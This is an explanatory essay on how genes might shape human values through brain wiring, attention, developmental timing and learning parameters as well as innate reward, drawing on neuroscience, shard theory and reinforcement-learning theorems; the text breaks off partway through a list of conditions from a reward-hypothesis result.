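# How genes shape values other than through reward: brain wiring, attention, developmental timing and learning parameters

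## How genes, learning and reward fit together

Both inheritance and experience shape what people and other animals come to want and avoid. An adult usually has views that a newborn lacks, such as which bakery is best or how to treat a guest. These are examples of *values*, the lasting preferences and aversions that guide an adult's choices. How genes contribute to values is an open question in neuroscience, psychology, philosophy and artificial intelligence.

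According to one common view, genes play a fairly small part in shaping values. They build a system that registers a few things as pleasant or painful, such as sweetness, warmth, injury and perhaps other people's approval, and general-purpose learning develops values from there. Critics reply that genes also shape how the brain is wired, what the young pay attention to, when periods of learning begin and end, and how fast each person learns. Both sides agree that innate rewards matter, but they disagree about whether two people with the same innate rewards and surroundings could still, for genetic reasons, grow up to value different things.

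### Sugar, a bakery and hospitality

*First Bites*, a review of research on feeding infants, describes a study at the Pennsylvania Hospital in which newborns had five minutes to drink either water or a sugar solution. They drank nearly three times as much sugar solution as water. Babies that young have had little chance to learn that sugar is good for them, so their liking for sweetness is a reasonable example of an innate reward. The *reward function* is the rule that turns events and bodily states into a signal of how pleasant or painful they are, and this signal drives learning.

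A child who keeps getting sweet buns at a bakery learns to like the bakery itself. That liking is a *learned value*, an estimate, built from experience, of how good a thing, act or situation is. Valuing hospitality is even further removed from a liking for sugar. Someone who values it will give up an evening for a guest and feel bad about turning a stranger away.

Experiments on rats suggest that the bakery could keep some of its appeal even if sugar lost its own. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes one by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats repeatedly saw a visual cue followed by sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever whose only effect was to show them the cue. But learned values are probably only partly independent of the original reward. In an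 earlier experiment by Rescorla, rats stopped reacting to a cue once its food had lost its value, yet kept reacting to a tone that had only ever come before the cue, so the value further removed from the food depended on it less.

Researchers understand much less about how people go from liking particular things, such as bakeries, to holding general values, such as hospitality. Rigoli suggests that people generalise. Someone who has learned to enjoy religious services, traditional dress and deference to parents may infer that these all involve "respecting tradition", and then pursue that for its own sake. Rigoli calls this speculative, and no experiment has tested it yet.

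### The simplest learning rule

Most formal work on learned value starts from a single line:

V becomes V + a(r − V)

Here V is the current learned value of something, r is the reward that has just arrived, and a is the *learning rate*, a number between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse things went than expected. The learner moves V towards r by a fraction a of this error.

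Suppose each bun is worth r = 10, the child starts with no opinion (V = 0), and a = 0.5.

| Visit | V before | r − V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

With a = 0.1, a child's learned value would rise to only 1, 1.9 and 2.71 over the same three buns. The gap between the children shrinks with further visits. After thirty, the slow learner is at about 9.6, and both children are approaching 10. If experience continues for long enough and is the same for both, the reward determines the final value and the learning rate affects only how quickly they reach it.

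The two children often have different experiences, because V also guides what each does next. Suppose the first bun is stale (r = −4) and neither child will go back to a bakery with a value below −1. The fast learner's value drops to −2, so that child never returns and the estimate is never corrected. The slow learner's value drops only to −0.4, so that child goes back, gets good buns, and ends up fond of the place. The children keep opposite preferences even though they have the same reward function and live on the same street.

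Fuller versions of the rule add the value of whatever comes next, reduced by a discount factor, so that the smell from the end of the street can acquire value too. These versions are also simplified, and Rigoli points out that most such models leave out what an animal knows about which outcome a cue predicts. The brain probably has no single learning rule. *The diversity of the plasticitome* (2026), an editorial on a collection of studies of synapses (the connections between neurons), concludes that learning rules differ between types of synapse and between circuits. These differences complicate the calculations, but they also mean that genes can vary more settings.

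### What fits into a genome

The human genome is too small to hold a list of every synapse in the brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries at most 2 bits, for a maximum of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with more than a thousand synapses each, or some 100 trillion synapses. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) calculates how many bits a complete list of them would take. Specifying the target of one synapse means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that comes to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, not counting the strength of each connection.

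The list is therefore about 600,000 times too long for the genome. Even a genome with nothing else to encode would have only one bit for about every 17,000 synapses. The neuroscientist Zador named this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck* and rounds it to a factor of a million. De Domenico (2025), in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, reaches a similar figure with a less economical code. The worm *C. elegans* has no such bottleneck. It has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a full table of their connections needs at most 90,000 bits, against about 200 million in the worm's genome.

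The human genome is too small to specify *arbitrary* wiring, meaning a pattern with no regularity that would shorten its description. Its six billion bits can distinguish at most 2 to the power of 6 billion cases, and a brain of human size has vastly more possible wirings than that, so almost none of them could be specified by a genome of that size. But a wiring that follows a short rule takes only enough information to state the rule. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Real brains do seem to have much of this regularity. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* reports that 131,811 neurons of the fruit fly fall into 8,453 cell types. Simulations by Shuvaev and colleagues, and by Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), also show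 that small artificial "genomes" can generate much larger networks that work.

Zador gives a second example of a short rule: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. This rule also fits in one sentence, but it leaves nearly all the work to a search guided by success. The two examples correspond fairly closely to the two sides of the debate about values. Both an innate wiring pattern and an innate reward that guides learning can pass through the bottleneck, so the arithmetic is no reason to prefer one to the other.

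The genome is also not the only source of structure at the start of life. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to a compressed model that the developing embryo unpacks, rather than to a blueprint. On their view, much of the embryo's structure comes from the physics and chemistry of cells, which the genome need not encode. De Domenico adds that developmental noise makes each brain's wiring partly unpredictable from its genes. Counting base pairs therefore understates how much structure a newborn brain has, though natural selection did not shape the part due to noise.

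Zador thinks innate wiring explains much of what animals can do. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore an open space outside the nest, which suggests that the ability to form maps is innate, though each map is learned. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. These examples show innate ability and behaviour, but they are less direct evidence about values. A deer mouse might dig a long tunnel because its motor circuits produce that pattern or because long tunnels feel good to it, and the fostering result fits both explanations.

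### Representations, architecture and timing

We can sort the kinds of rule that genes might use with a scheme from *Rethinking Innateness* (Elman, Bates and colleagues, 1996), which divides innate constraints on the mind into three kinds. Constraints on *representations* fix the fine pattern of synapses in the cortex, and so the knowledge or attitude that the pattern carries. In an artificial neural network, this would mean setting the connection weights by hand before any training. Constraints on *architecture* fix the layout but not the weights. Layout covers the properties of single neurons (including how they learn), the layers and cell density within a region, and the connections between regions and to the senses (Elman, 1999, *Origins of language*). Constraints on *timing* fix when things happen, such as when a sense begins to work or when synapses grow and die back.

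Elman and colleagues argue that detailed innate knowledge is very rare in the synapses of the cortex. They cite the size of the genome, as well as experiments in which researchers moved pieces of fetal cortex from one area to another, or rerouted signals from the eyes to cortex that normally handles sound. The tissue took on properties suited to its new input. This seems to be strong evidence for their claim about the cortex, but it has little force for older structures below it, where the wiring can be quite specific. For example, mice react defensively to a looming shape, a response that Zador counts as innate.

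The same book distinguishes the mechanism of an innate tendency from its content. A highly specific preference shared by every member of a species need not have an equally specific innate cause. For example, young chicks imprint on an object, usually their mother, and follow it. In the model that Elman and colleagues describe, a fairly crude bias below the cortex and a general learning system together produce the attachment to one particular object.

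### The routes open to genes

Elman's scheme has no separate category for reward, and it sorts constraints by their form rather than by their effect on preferences. A longer list is more useful for explaining values, and the learning rule helps show how the items on it differ.

- Reward: genes settle which events make r positive or negative, and how strongly.
- Large-scale wiring: genes settle which regions connect and where the senses deliver their signals, and hence which things the brain can tell apart and give a V of their own.
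- Attention: an innate tendency to look at or listen to some things first (an *attention bias*) gives those things more updates. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces at first sight, as Zador notes.
- Timing: the learning rate for some kinds of experience may be high at one age and close to zero at another. A stretch of development in which an experience has lasting effects that it would have only weakly, or not at all, at other ages is a *critical period*. Hormones that permanently alter the brain at a certain age also belong here.
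- Readiness for particular associations (*prepared learning*): the learning rate may be higher for some pairings of cue and outcome than for others.
- Built-in behaviour that selects experience: an animal learns only about what it meets. Zador imagines a fruit-eater with an innate tendency to look for trees, which must then learn where the local fruit grows.
- Learning parameters: these are general settings such as the learning rate, the discounting of the future, the readiness to explore and the sensitivity to reward or punishment. Individuals may inherit different ones.

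Defenders of the reward-centred account can accept much of this list. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a small, mostly innate part that steers it. It also allows for innate architecture, innate learning parameters and a brainstem mechanism that draws attention to faces and speech. The remaining dispute is over how much these affect what people end up wanting.

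The entry on wiring concerns how the brain tells things apart, and Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that this is harder to separate from caring about them than it seems. In her example, Masha no longer follows the religion she was raised in but still plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or not?". The question changes what she eats, although she no longer gives the dietary law any weight. Aronowitz concludes that some of a person's values lie in how they divide up their options. Masha's divisions come from her upbringing, so the case is no evidence about genes. But if genes influence which divisions come easily to a young brain, they could influence choices without changing r.

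### Narrow and wide reward, and a test

Several of these routes could themselves work through reward. For example, infants may look at faces because they find it pleasant. Whether that counts against the critics depends on how broadly "reward" is defined.

A *narrow reward function* depends only on present sensory input and the present state of the body, not on the person's age, history or opinions. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) model reward this way in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. In their model, the body has an ideal level for each variable it regulates, "drive" measures the distance from that ideal, and the reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive. For example, suppose the only variable is blood sugar and its ideal level is 100. At a level of 90, a drink that adds 5 cuts the distance from 10 to 5, so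 the reward is 5. At a level of 100, the same drink increases the distance from 0 to 5, so the reward is −5.

A *wide reward function* may also depend on age, past experience and learned concepts, so being a good host can be rewarding in itself. Rigoli uses the term in roughly this way, counting learned incentives as part of the reward function. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, contrasts two similar views and argues that both have problems. If reward is only a simple innate signal, then science and love are only means of triggering it. If reward is the achievement of acquired goals, we still need to explain how people acquire those goals. The obvious explanation is learning, but learning already requires a reward.

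If "reward" is defined broadly, almost any genetic influence on values can be described as an effect on reward. A critical period becomes a reward that changes with age, and an attention bias becomes a reward for looking. These descriptions may sometimes be correct. But a reward function with separate terms for every age and concept is no longer a short list of innate pleasures and pains. The claim that genes work only through reward therefore has little content unless "reward" is defined narrowly.

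A *non-reward channel* is a route by which genes change lasting preferences while the narrow reward function stays the same. The test for one is to hold the narrow reward function fixed, vary the factor in question, and see whether lasting preferences differ. The difference must remain after the factor has gone and both groups have had time to catch up. Otherwise it may only reflect learning speed, like the gap between the fast and slow learners after three buns. A difference in upbringing alone isn't enough evidence, since everyone agrees that different experience produces different learned values. To test the effect of timing, for example, a study would give the same experience at two different ages.

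Even a clear result can be described in more than one way. *You Are What You (First) Eat*, a review of early nutrition, reports trials in which researchers gave infants an unpalatable formula at various ages. The trials found that exposure before about four months determined how pleasant the flavour seemed. One could say that early exposure left a durable learned value, or that it changed the reward the taste itself produces. In the second case, the reward function is a wide one because it depends on past experience. A narrow reward function with a constant learning rate can't explain the result in either case.

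## The case for a compact innate reward function, and the objections to it

The genomic bottleneck is compatible with both innate wiring and innate reward, so people who think genes shape values mainly through reward need further reasons. They argue roughly as follows.

1. The genome is small compared with a description of an adult brain.
2. Most of the brain starts without useful content and learns from scratch.
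3. A general learner needs something to tell it what to learn.
4. A rule that rewards or punishes an event takes very little space to write down.
5. Evolution therefore put most of its knowledge about how to live into rewards, and learning does the rest.

This argument combines two claims. The first, *compactness*, is that the innate reward function has a short description. The second, *exclusivity*, is that genes affect values only, or almost only, through that function. An objection can weaken one claim without weakening the other.

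### A thousand lines of code

The second and third steps come mostly from Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. *Two subsystems* calls the part of the brain that learns from scratch the *learning subsystem*. It makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its adjustable connections start at random values, so its early output is useless to the animal. The *steering subsystem*, roughly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the species' instincts and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks differences between steering subsystems are the main reason people learn human things and squirrels learn squirrel things, although their learning algorithms are vaguely similar. A human brainstem might reward high status, and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts in autumn.

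The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a version of the fourth step in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with Marblestone, who had worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind. Patel wondered how such a small genome could build an intelligent brain. He said a reward function in Python code is literally a line, so a thousand of them would not take up much space. Marblestone agreed but added that the genome must also describe the learning algorithm, the basic architecture, and all the rules about spiders, friends, mothers, mating and eye contact.

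At 50 characters a line, a thousand lines take up 50,000 bytes, or 1/15,000 of the genome's 750 megabytes. This comparison makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because "If a spider is near, subtract 10" is short only if something else has already worked out whether a spider is near. Marblestone accepted that the innate part of the brain needs its own machinery for vision, hearing, touch and navigation, and he had no figure for how much DNA that takes.

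Byrnes guesses that the innate reward circuitry would fill perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), while a list of everything an adult likes and wants would fill millions or billions. He has also guessed, with low confidence, that the human hypothalamus would need a few thousand lines. Nobody has written any of these programs. But even 100,000 lines would take up less than 1% of the genome's capacity, so the reward circuitry could be much larger than he guesses and still be small relative to the genome.

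Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, add physical evidence. Recent atlases of the mouse brain sort neurons by the genes they express. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the most types. Learning regions seem to grow by repeating a few types, while steering regions grow by adding new ones. Marblestone suggested to Patel that this is because cells that must connect without learning need distinctive proteins to recognise each other.

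The atlases are good evidence that genes specify the steering regions in more detail than the cortex. They are weaker evidence about reward, because the steering regions do much else. Chen and Macosko's main example of the regions' complexity is swallowing, which coordinates dozens of muscles and has to keep food out of the airway. Nobody knows what share of the cell types helps to compute reward. Chen and Macosko also describe the reward function as "high-dimensional", with separate terms for things as different as itch, nausea and loneliness, so it includes more than a handful of pleasures and pains, even if it may be compact compared with a whole brain.

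The case for a compact innate reward function gives little support to the claim that genes shape values only through reward, because rules about timing and attention can be just as compact. "Learn fast before the age of two and slowly afterwards" and "look at faces first" are also one line of code each.

### What the defenders already concede

Byrnes doesn't defend strict exclusivity. He thinks that learning algorithms and their settings are innate, and that the large-scale wiring of the cortex is also mostly or entirely innate and biases each region towards learning particular kinds of pattern. The steering subsystem can also act without the learner's help, as Byrnes thinks it does when mice flee from a looming shape.

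Byrnes includes attention because curiosity alone has no direction. A curious learner might spend its life finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. He therefore suspects that a human-like learner needs a drive to attend to people and language, at least early on. Such a drive could work differently from the forced attention to faces and speech that he attributes to the brainstem. An infant who finds faces rewarding learns to look at them again. A reflex that turns the infant's eyes toward faces need not involve reward, but it still leads the infant to learn more about faces than about other objects.

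*Two subsystems* claims that all motivations ultimately come from the steering subsystem, with no exceptions. That subsystem also directs attention and sends settings to parts of the learner, so the claim could be true even if some genetic effects on values bypass reward.

Marblestone concedes more. He favours the term *loss function*, which in machine learning means any measure of error that training tries to reduce. The error in predicting the next sound can serve as a training signal, just as a reward can. He told Patel that evolution may have built many loss functions for different brain areas, "turned on at different stages of development", together forming a curriculum. He also allowed that evolution may have changed the architecture. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he says the steering subsystem controls both what the learner learns from and when. Such a schedule goes beyond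 a narrow reward function, which has no term for age.

An example in Asterisk shows how broad the term "reward" can be. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Dopamine neurons in its brain respond according to whether a note comes closer to the remembered song or moves further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The instinct to copy a tutor might have a short genetic description, but the reward function it produces depends on both a memory and the bird's company.

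### Concepts without an address

Alex Turner, who works on *AI alignment* (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), argues that genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. Such a circuit might seem the simplest design if natural selection favoured people who feared death.

He starts from a similar problem in AI. Suppose engineers want a system that values trees. They expect it to learn a concept of "tree" during training, but before training they don't know which parts of the network will represent that concept or in what form, so they can't yet write code that reads the network and counts the trees in its model of the world.

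Turner thinks the same difficulty applies to the genome. Children have to learn what death is, and the neurons that come to represent the concept differ from person to person. Byrnes accepts this point, though he grants that the concept might appear in the same small patch of the temporal lobe in most people. The exact neurons would still vary, and young children don't yet have the concept, so genes could not specify which neurons to wire to a fear circuit. Turner makes the same argument about detecting thoughts of family, status, cheating on a partner or seeking power.

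Signals from the senses, by contrast, arrive at predictable places. Turner does not dispute that genes could connect a crude detector for cute faces to the cells that carry signals out of the eye, and that the detector could then trigger a reward.

One reply is that concepts might form in reliable positions relative to each other, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people somewhere beyond. Turner answers that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the location of "person" in sighted brains would fail in a blind person, yet blind people care about others. This counts against a fixed location but, as Turner admits, doesn't rule out every possible detector. His estimates of the chance that genes have such access to several interesting mental events have ranged from about 3% to 8%.

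He concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

- The problem is solvable, and the genome has solved it.
- The genome has solved it in a way that AI designers can't copy.
- The genome can't directly address most of the concepts that people care about.

Turner thinks either the first or the third option would be very important for AI alignment. If the genome found a solution, engineers might find one too. If it never did, people reliably come to care about their families without any innate circuit that recognises the idea of family, and engineers might use equally indirect methods. He favours the third option.

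The argument seems strong against a directly wired fear of death, but it is just as strong against an innate *reward* triggered by the thought of death, which would need the same detector. It is therefore little help in deciding whether reward matters more than other routes. Turner's own list of what genes probably specify includes the learning architecture and the learning settings of different brain regions, as well as reward.

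### Learned predictors of innate reactions

Byrnes proposes a way that simple instincts could become attached to learned concepts. The genome can specify where the flinch circuit is, but not where the concept "spider" will be. A learning circuit can then learn to predict flinching from activity in the rest of the brain. Byrnes calls such predictors *Thought Assessors*.

A toy version shows why this needs no address for the concept. Give each concept a weight w, starting at zero. The predicted flinch P is the sum of the weights of the concepts now active, and y is 1 if the innate circuit causes a flinch and 0 if it doesn't. After each event, the weight of every active concept changes by the familiar rule:

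w becomes w + a(y − P)

With a = 0.5, three events give:

| Event | y | P | Spider | Kitchen | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kitchen, no spider | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Spider in the garden | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a friend now says "there's a spider on your back", the spider concept becomes active and the predicted flinch is 0.75, even though you haven't seen one. Genes supplied a crude detector for small, dark, fast-moving things and a rule for learning to predict its effects, and you learned the link between the concept and the flinch from experience.

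Byrnes suggests that there may be hundreds to thousands of these predictors. One would estimate how good or bad a thought is overall, and others would anticipate goosebumps, crying or flight. One of his best-developed cases, recounted in Asterisk, is laughter. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A predictor of laughter could gradually learn to respond to more abstract combinations of danger and safety, such as a joke that threatens someone's dignity.

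The idea applies to more than reward. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a model of infant vision in which an innate cue, one object making another move, helps a learner to identify hands. An innate face detector draws attention to the eyes, and the learner then works out where people are looking by assuming that eyes tend to follow hands. These innate signals guide the learning of concepts and don't have to feel pleasant.

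The evidence for Byrnes's version is still indirect. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that signal to different compartments of a learning centre, which fits the idea of many specialised teaching signals. But Marblestone admits in Asterisk that the theory lacks full biological and algorithmic detail, and that without better brain maps, researchers testing it would not know quite what to look for.

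If the theory is right, it strongly supports compactness, because a few innate triggers can govern reactions to ideas that no ancestor ever had. It supports exclusivity less, because each predictor has a learning rate, a set of possible inputs and perhaps a period when it learns best. Two people with identical flinch circuits could inherit different settings for the predictor and grow up with different fears. Those settings would count as a non-reward channel if the difference lasted after both people had ample experience of spiders.

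### Shard theory and evolved adaptations

Turner's argument became part of *shard theory*, which he and Quintin Pope set out in 2022. In their account, a person's values are a large collection of learned tendencies that grow out of crude innate reward circuits, and each tendency is active in certain contexts. Turner and Pope also assume that most of the brain's circuits start out largely random and learn from scratch. Byrnes, whose work strongly influenced the theory, dislikes the word "crude" and thinks the reward circuitry is intricate in its own way.

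The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that shard theory revives the "blank slate", the idea that upbringing and culture determine nearly everything in the mind. One of his objections is that Turner's argument would also rule out spines and hearts, since genes can't locate those after building them either. Miller says that genes spread when they build better bodies, which doesn't require the genome to find a finished adaptation and read its design.

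Pope replied that they were describing a limit on how an innate circuit can connect to a learned model of the world, much as chemistry limits what can happen inside a cell. Pope seems to be right, because a concept of death, unlike a spine, doesn't develop in a predictable place from predictable tissue. Turner agrees that evolution shaped people to avoid dying. He denies only that it did so with a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death.

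Miller was defending evolved adaptations in general, but his examples work better as illustrations of how genes could influence learned values outside the reward function. Some jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators from behind, and many prey animals have eyes on the sides of their heads. These features help an animal avoid death even if it has no concept of death. They also change what the animal notices, and so what it can learn to fear, without changing how unpleasant anything is.

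He also points out that genes can rely on regular features of the environment. Lungs need air to develop properly, and a developing brain reliably encounters gravity, solid objects and other people. Short rules can specify a great deal of wiring, and a reliable environment can help to complete it. Pope was therefore too quick to infer that most of the brain must be learned because the genome holds so little information.

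The "blank slate" charge is mostly mistaken. Miller's main evidence is that human values are heritable, but Pope and Turner never said that everyone has the same reward circuits. Pope expects these circuits to vary between people and mentions fox domestication as a sign that they vary within a species. Inherited differences in reward circuits could therefore produce inherited differences in values. Inherited differences in attention or learning rate could do the same, so heritability doesn't specifically support the reward explanation.

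Animals reliably respond to predators, mates and offspring. Turner asked Miller how different their behaviour would look if evolution could never select directly for an abstract concept, and suspects that nobody would notice the difference. If so, we cannot tell which route produced a behaviour by showing that it is adaptive.

### Older circuits and temporary detectors

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks Turner's account starts too late in evolution. Organisms were finding food and avoiding danger long before any animal had a cortex, so the genome already had control systems with their own goals. When brains that build models of the world evolved, they could take signals from those older systems through *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state.

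Kulveit describes the goals as *fixed priors*. In theories that treat the brain as a prediction machine, a prior is an expectation held before new evidence arrives. Most priors change with experience, but a fixed one doesn't. If a brain has a fixed expectation of not being hungry, hunger creates an error that it can remove only by eating, not by revising the expectation. Meanwhile, the brain learns a model of the world that includes which things affect hunger, and concepts such as "bakery" become linked to the goal. In the same way, merely thinking about a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon can set off bodily fear.

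Turner accepted that his essay should have discussed these older systems. But he asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts, and he doubted that bodily signals make love of family much easier to explain. Kulveit's proposal weakens the claim that values are inaccessible to genes, because a learned link gives indirect access. It does less to weaken the claim that the innate reward function is compact, because reusing old circuits saves space and a fixed expectation about hunger works much like the ideal level in Keramati and Gutkin's model of bodily reward. Much of the disagreement may be about whether to call the resulting signal a reward or a prediction error.

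Jacob Cannell, who also writes on AI and the brain, goes further and says that evolution has solved Turner's problem many times. He calls the solution *proxy matching*. An innate circuit detects a rough stand-in for the thing that matters. During some phase of learning, one developing circuit in the learner matches the detector's activity more closely than any other. That circuit gains the connection to behaviour and gradually replaces the detector. The detector can be very simple because it only has to distinguish the right circuit from the alternatives available at that time.

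Cannell's model case is imprinting in chicks, where the detector needs to respond only to something large that moves and stays nearby. He extends the idea to human sexual attraction and, in two stages, to jealousy: attraction first fixes attention on a particular person, and then signs of interest such as smiles and gaze help to identify a rival. He also points to errors expected from crude detectors, such as a chick's attachment to a human or a person's anger at an inanimate object. These errors fit the theory, but Cannell chose cases that were already well known. Turner objects that imprinting relies on things the chick can see, which were never inaccessible. This objection works for imprinting but less clearly for jealousy, where the detectors respond to visible signs while the emotion becomes attached to a belief about what someone else feels.

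Proxy matching resembles Byrnes's predictors in using a simple innate signal to pick out a learned circuit, but the two differ in timing. In the spider example, the flinch circuit can keep correcting the predictor for life. In Cannell's account, the detector has most of its influence during one phase, after which the learned circuit takes over. Two animals with the same detector and the same rewards could therefore form different lasting attachments if the phase came at different ages. This directly challenges exclusivity. It doesn't challenge compactness, because a crude detector and a start date take little information to specify.

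### How much content motivation needs

The most systematic case for a larger innate endowment predates this debate. In *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005) take David Hume's point that no statement about what *is* the case implies what *ought* to be, and apply it to learning. A learner can see and hear that a man is tall and nearby, but not that he is worth wanting. The same man is attractive to his wife and sexually aversive to his daughter. A learner that only finds patterns in what it senses would never discover such values, so Tooby and colleagues conclude that some standards of good and bad must be innate.

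This is a convincing argument against a learner with no innate values. But defenders of a compact reward function already accept it, since an innate reward function is such a set of standards. Tooby and colleagues themselves say the real debate is about how large the innate core must be.

Tooby and colleagues argue that the innate core of values is large because different areas of life need different standards. A program that judged food by its kindness, or friends by their flavour and calories, would choose badly. Mates, children, predators, rivals and disease also need their own standards. Each area has several, and those for food include salt, sweetness, bitterness, fat, the smell of decay and the stage of a pregnancy. Tooby and colleagues would add an item to the core only when known ways of learning can't derive it from the others. Walking, for instance, doesn't need its own motive because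 it gets people to other things they want. The researchers concede that little progress has been made on a full inventory, so the size of the core is still an estimate from examples.

Their examples count against the simplest form of the "short list of innate rewards", but not necessarily against compactness. Fifty areas with twenty standards each would make a thousand rules, the number Patel thought the genome could easily hold. The two sides may be describing much the same set of rules, which one calls large compared with sugar and pain and the other calls small compared with a brain.

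The rules may be longer than they look, however. For snakes, Tooby and colleagues describe a system that recognises something snake-like, tracks its distance from oneself or one's child, and makes closeness increasingly unpleasant. The system also adjusts when other people look frightened of a snake, but not when they look frightened of a rabbit. Even this modest value requires a rough concept of a snake and a rule about whom to learn from. To limit what must be innate, they propose a *minimal sufficient specification*, the simplest cue that reliably picks out the right things, which experience can then enrich. A single cue might be enough for a developing brain to begin telling males from females. Byrnes and Cannell later proposed something similar, although Tooby and colleagues presented their proposal as a case for innate ideas.

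They have a stronger objection to the claim that genes shape values only through reward. Most models define reward as a single number. Tooby and colleagues accept that the brain needs something like it to compare a meal with an escape route, but they consider it a small part of motivation. Fear also changes perception, hormones, heart rate and memory. Someone who meets a snake may therefore notice different things and remember them longer than someone who has an equally unpleasant headache. Byrnes could place all these effects in the steering subsystem without giving up his theory, but the subsystem would then include much more than reward.

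## Formal results on whether attention and timing can be rewritten as reward

Turner, Byrnes and their critics argue mainly from examples, and most of these, like the infant who looks at faces, can be described either as reward or as something else. Whether a theorist can always write a reward function with the same result as an innate effect on attention or timing is partly a mathematical question. Several theorems from reinforcement learning, the field of computer science that studies agents which learn from reward, help to answer it. Researchers developed these theorems mostly with software and robots in mind, so applying them to genes takes some reinterpretation.

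### Every behaviour maximises some reward

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each situation. It is *optimal* for a reward function if no other policy collects more reward in the long run. Researchers usually start with a reward function and search for an optimal policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) instead started with a policy, described every reward function that would make it optimal, and found that many different ones usually fit.

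A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behavior, because it makes every policy optimal. For this reason, as Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, no single experiment can show that an agent's reward is anything other than constant. Ambiguity can remain even with full knowledge of an agent's optimal policy and its environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) assumes both in a numerical example, where the fitted reward function reproduced the policy closely but did not match the true reward function.

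Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a less trivial reward function, which assigns 1 to whatever the agent actually does in each situation and 0 to anything else. Someone who always walks past the bakery then gets 1 for walking past it and 0 for going in. The same method works for a thermostat. So if "it is all reward" means only that some reward function fits the behaviour, the claim can't be false, and it gives no information about what genes do.

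Armstrong and Mindermann go on to treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a *planner*, which is everything that turns reward into action, including biases and mistakes. Any reward function can produce any behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. The usual remedy would be to prefer the simplest pair, but they show that this doesn't work. A planner that ignores reward, combined with a reward of zero, is about as short to describe as any pair that fits. Reversing both parts also costs almost nothing, so simplicity can't tell a person who loves buns from one who hates them and reliably picks what they hate. (This assumes a reasonable programming language for measuring length, and they have no exact definition of "reasonable".)

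In this scheme, attention biases, learning rates and critical periods all belong to the planner. The dispute about genes and values is therefore partly about where the planner ends and the reward function begins. Observing adult behaviour can't settle that, even across many environments. Settling it requires other evidence, such as knowledge of the brain's circuits.

### Goals that depend on the past

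The copying recipe handles one policy at a time. It is harder to write a reward function that makes several policies equally acceptable and all others worse. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a *Markov* reward function, which depends only on the latest step, can always do this. A narrow reward function is a Markov reward function whose "state" contains only sensory input and the condition of the body.

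"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that some tasks can't be expressed as a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. One of its counterexamples has the same structure as a puzzle in which a child should have a bun at breakfast or at lunch, but not both or neither. Suppose a breakfast bun earns x, a lunch bun earns y regardless of what the child had at breakfast, and a meal without a bun earns 0. For a lunch bun alone to beat no bun at all, y must be positive. For a breakfast bun alone to beat two buns, x must be greater than x + y, so y must be negative. No numbers satisfy both conditions.

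Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, 200 for each setting they tried. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no matching reward function. The share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

The bun puzzle has an easy way out, however. If the child's state at lunch includes a full or an empty stomach, the reward can be positive for a hungry child's bun and negative for a full child's. How much a Markov reward can express therefore depends on what the state records. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, turned this into an exact account. They began with an agent's preferences over whole histories, and over gambles between histories, and proved that a Markov reward function can represent the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

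- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers P to Q and Q to R, it prefers P to R.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, never changes which is better.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q better than R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
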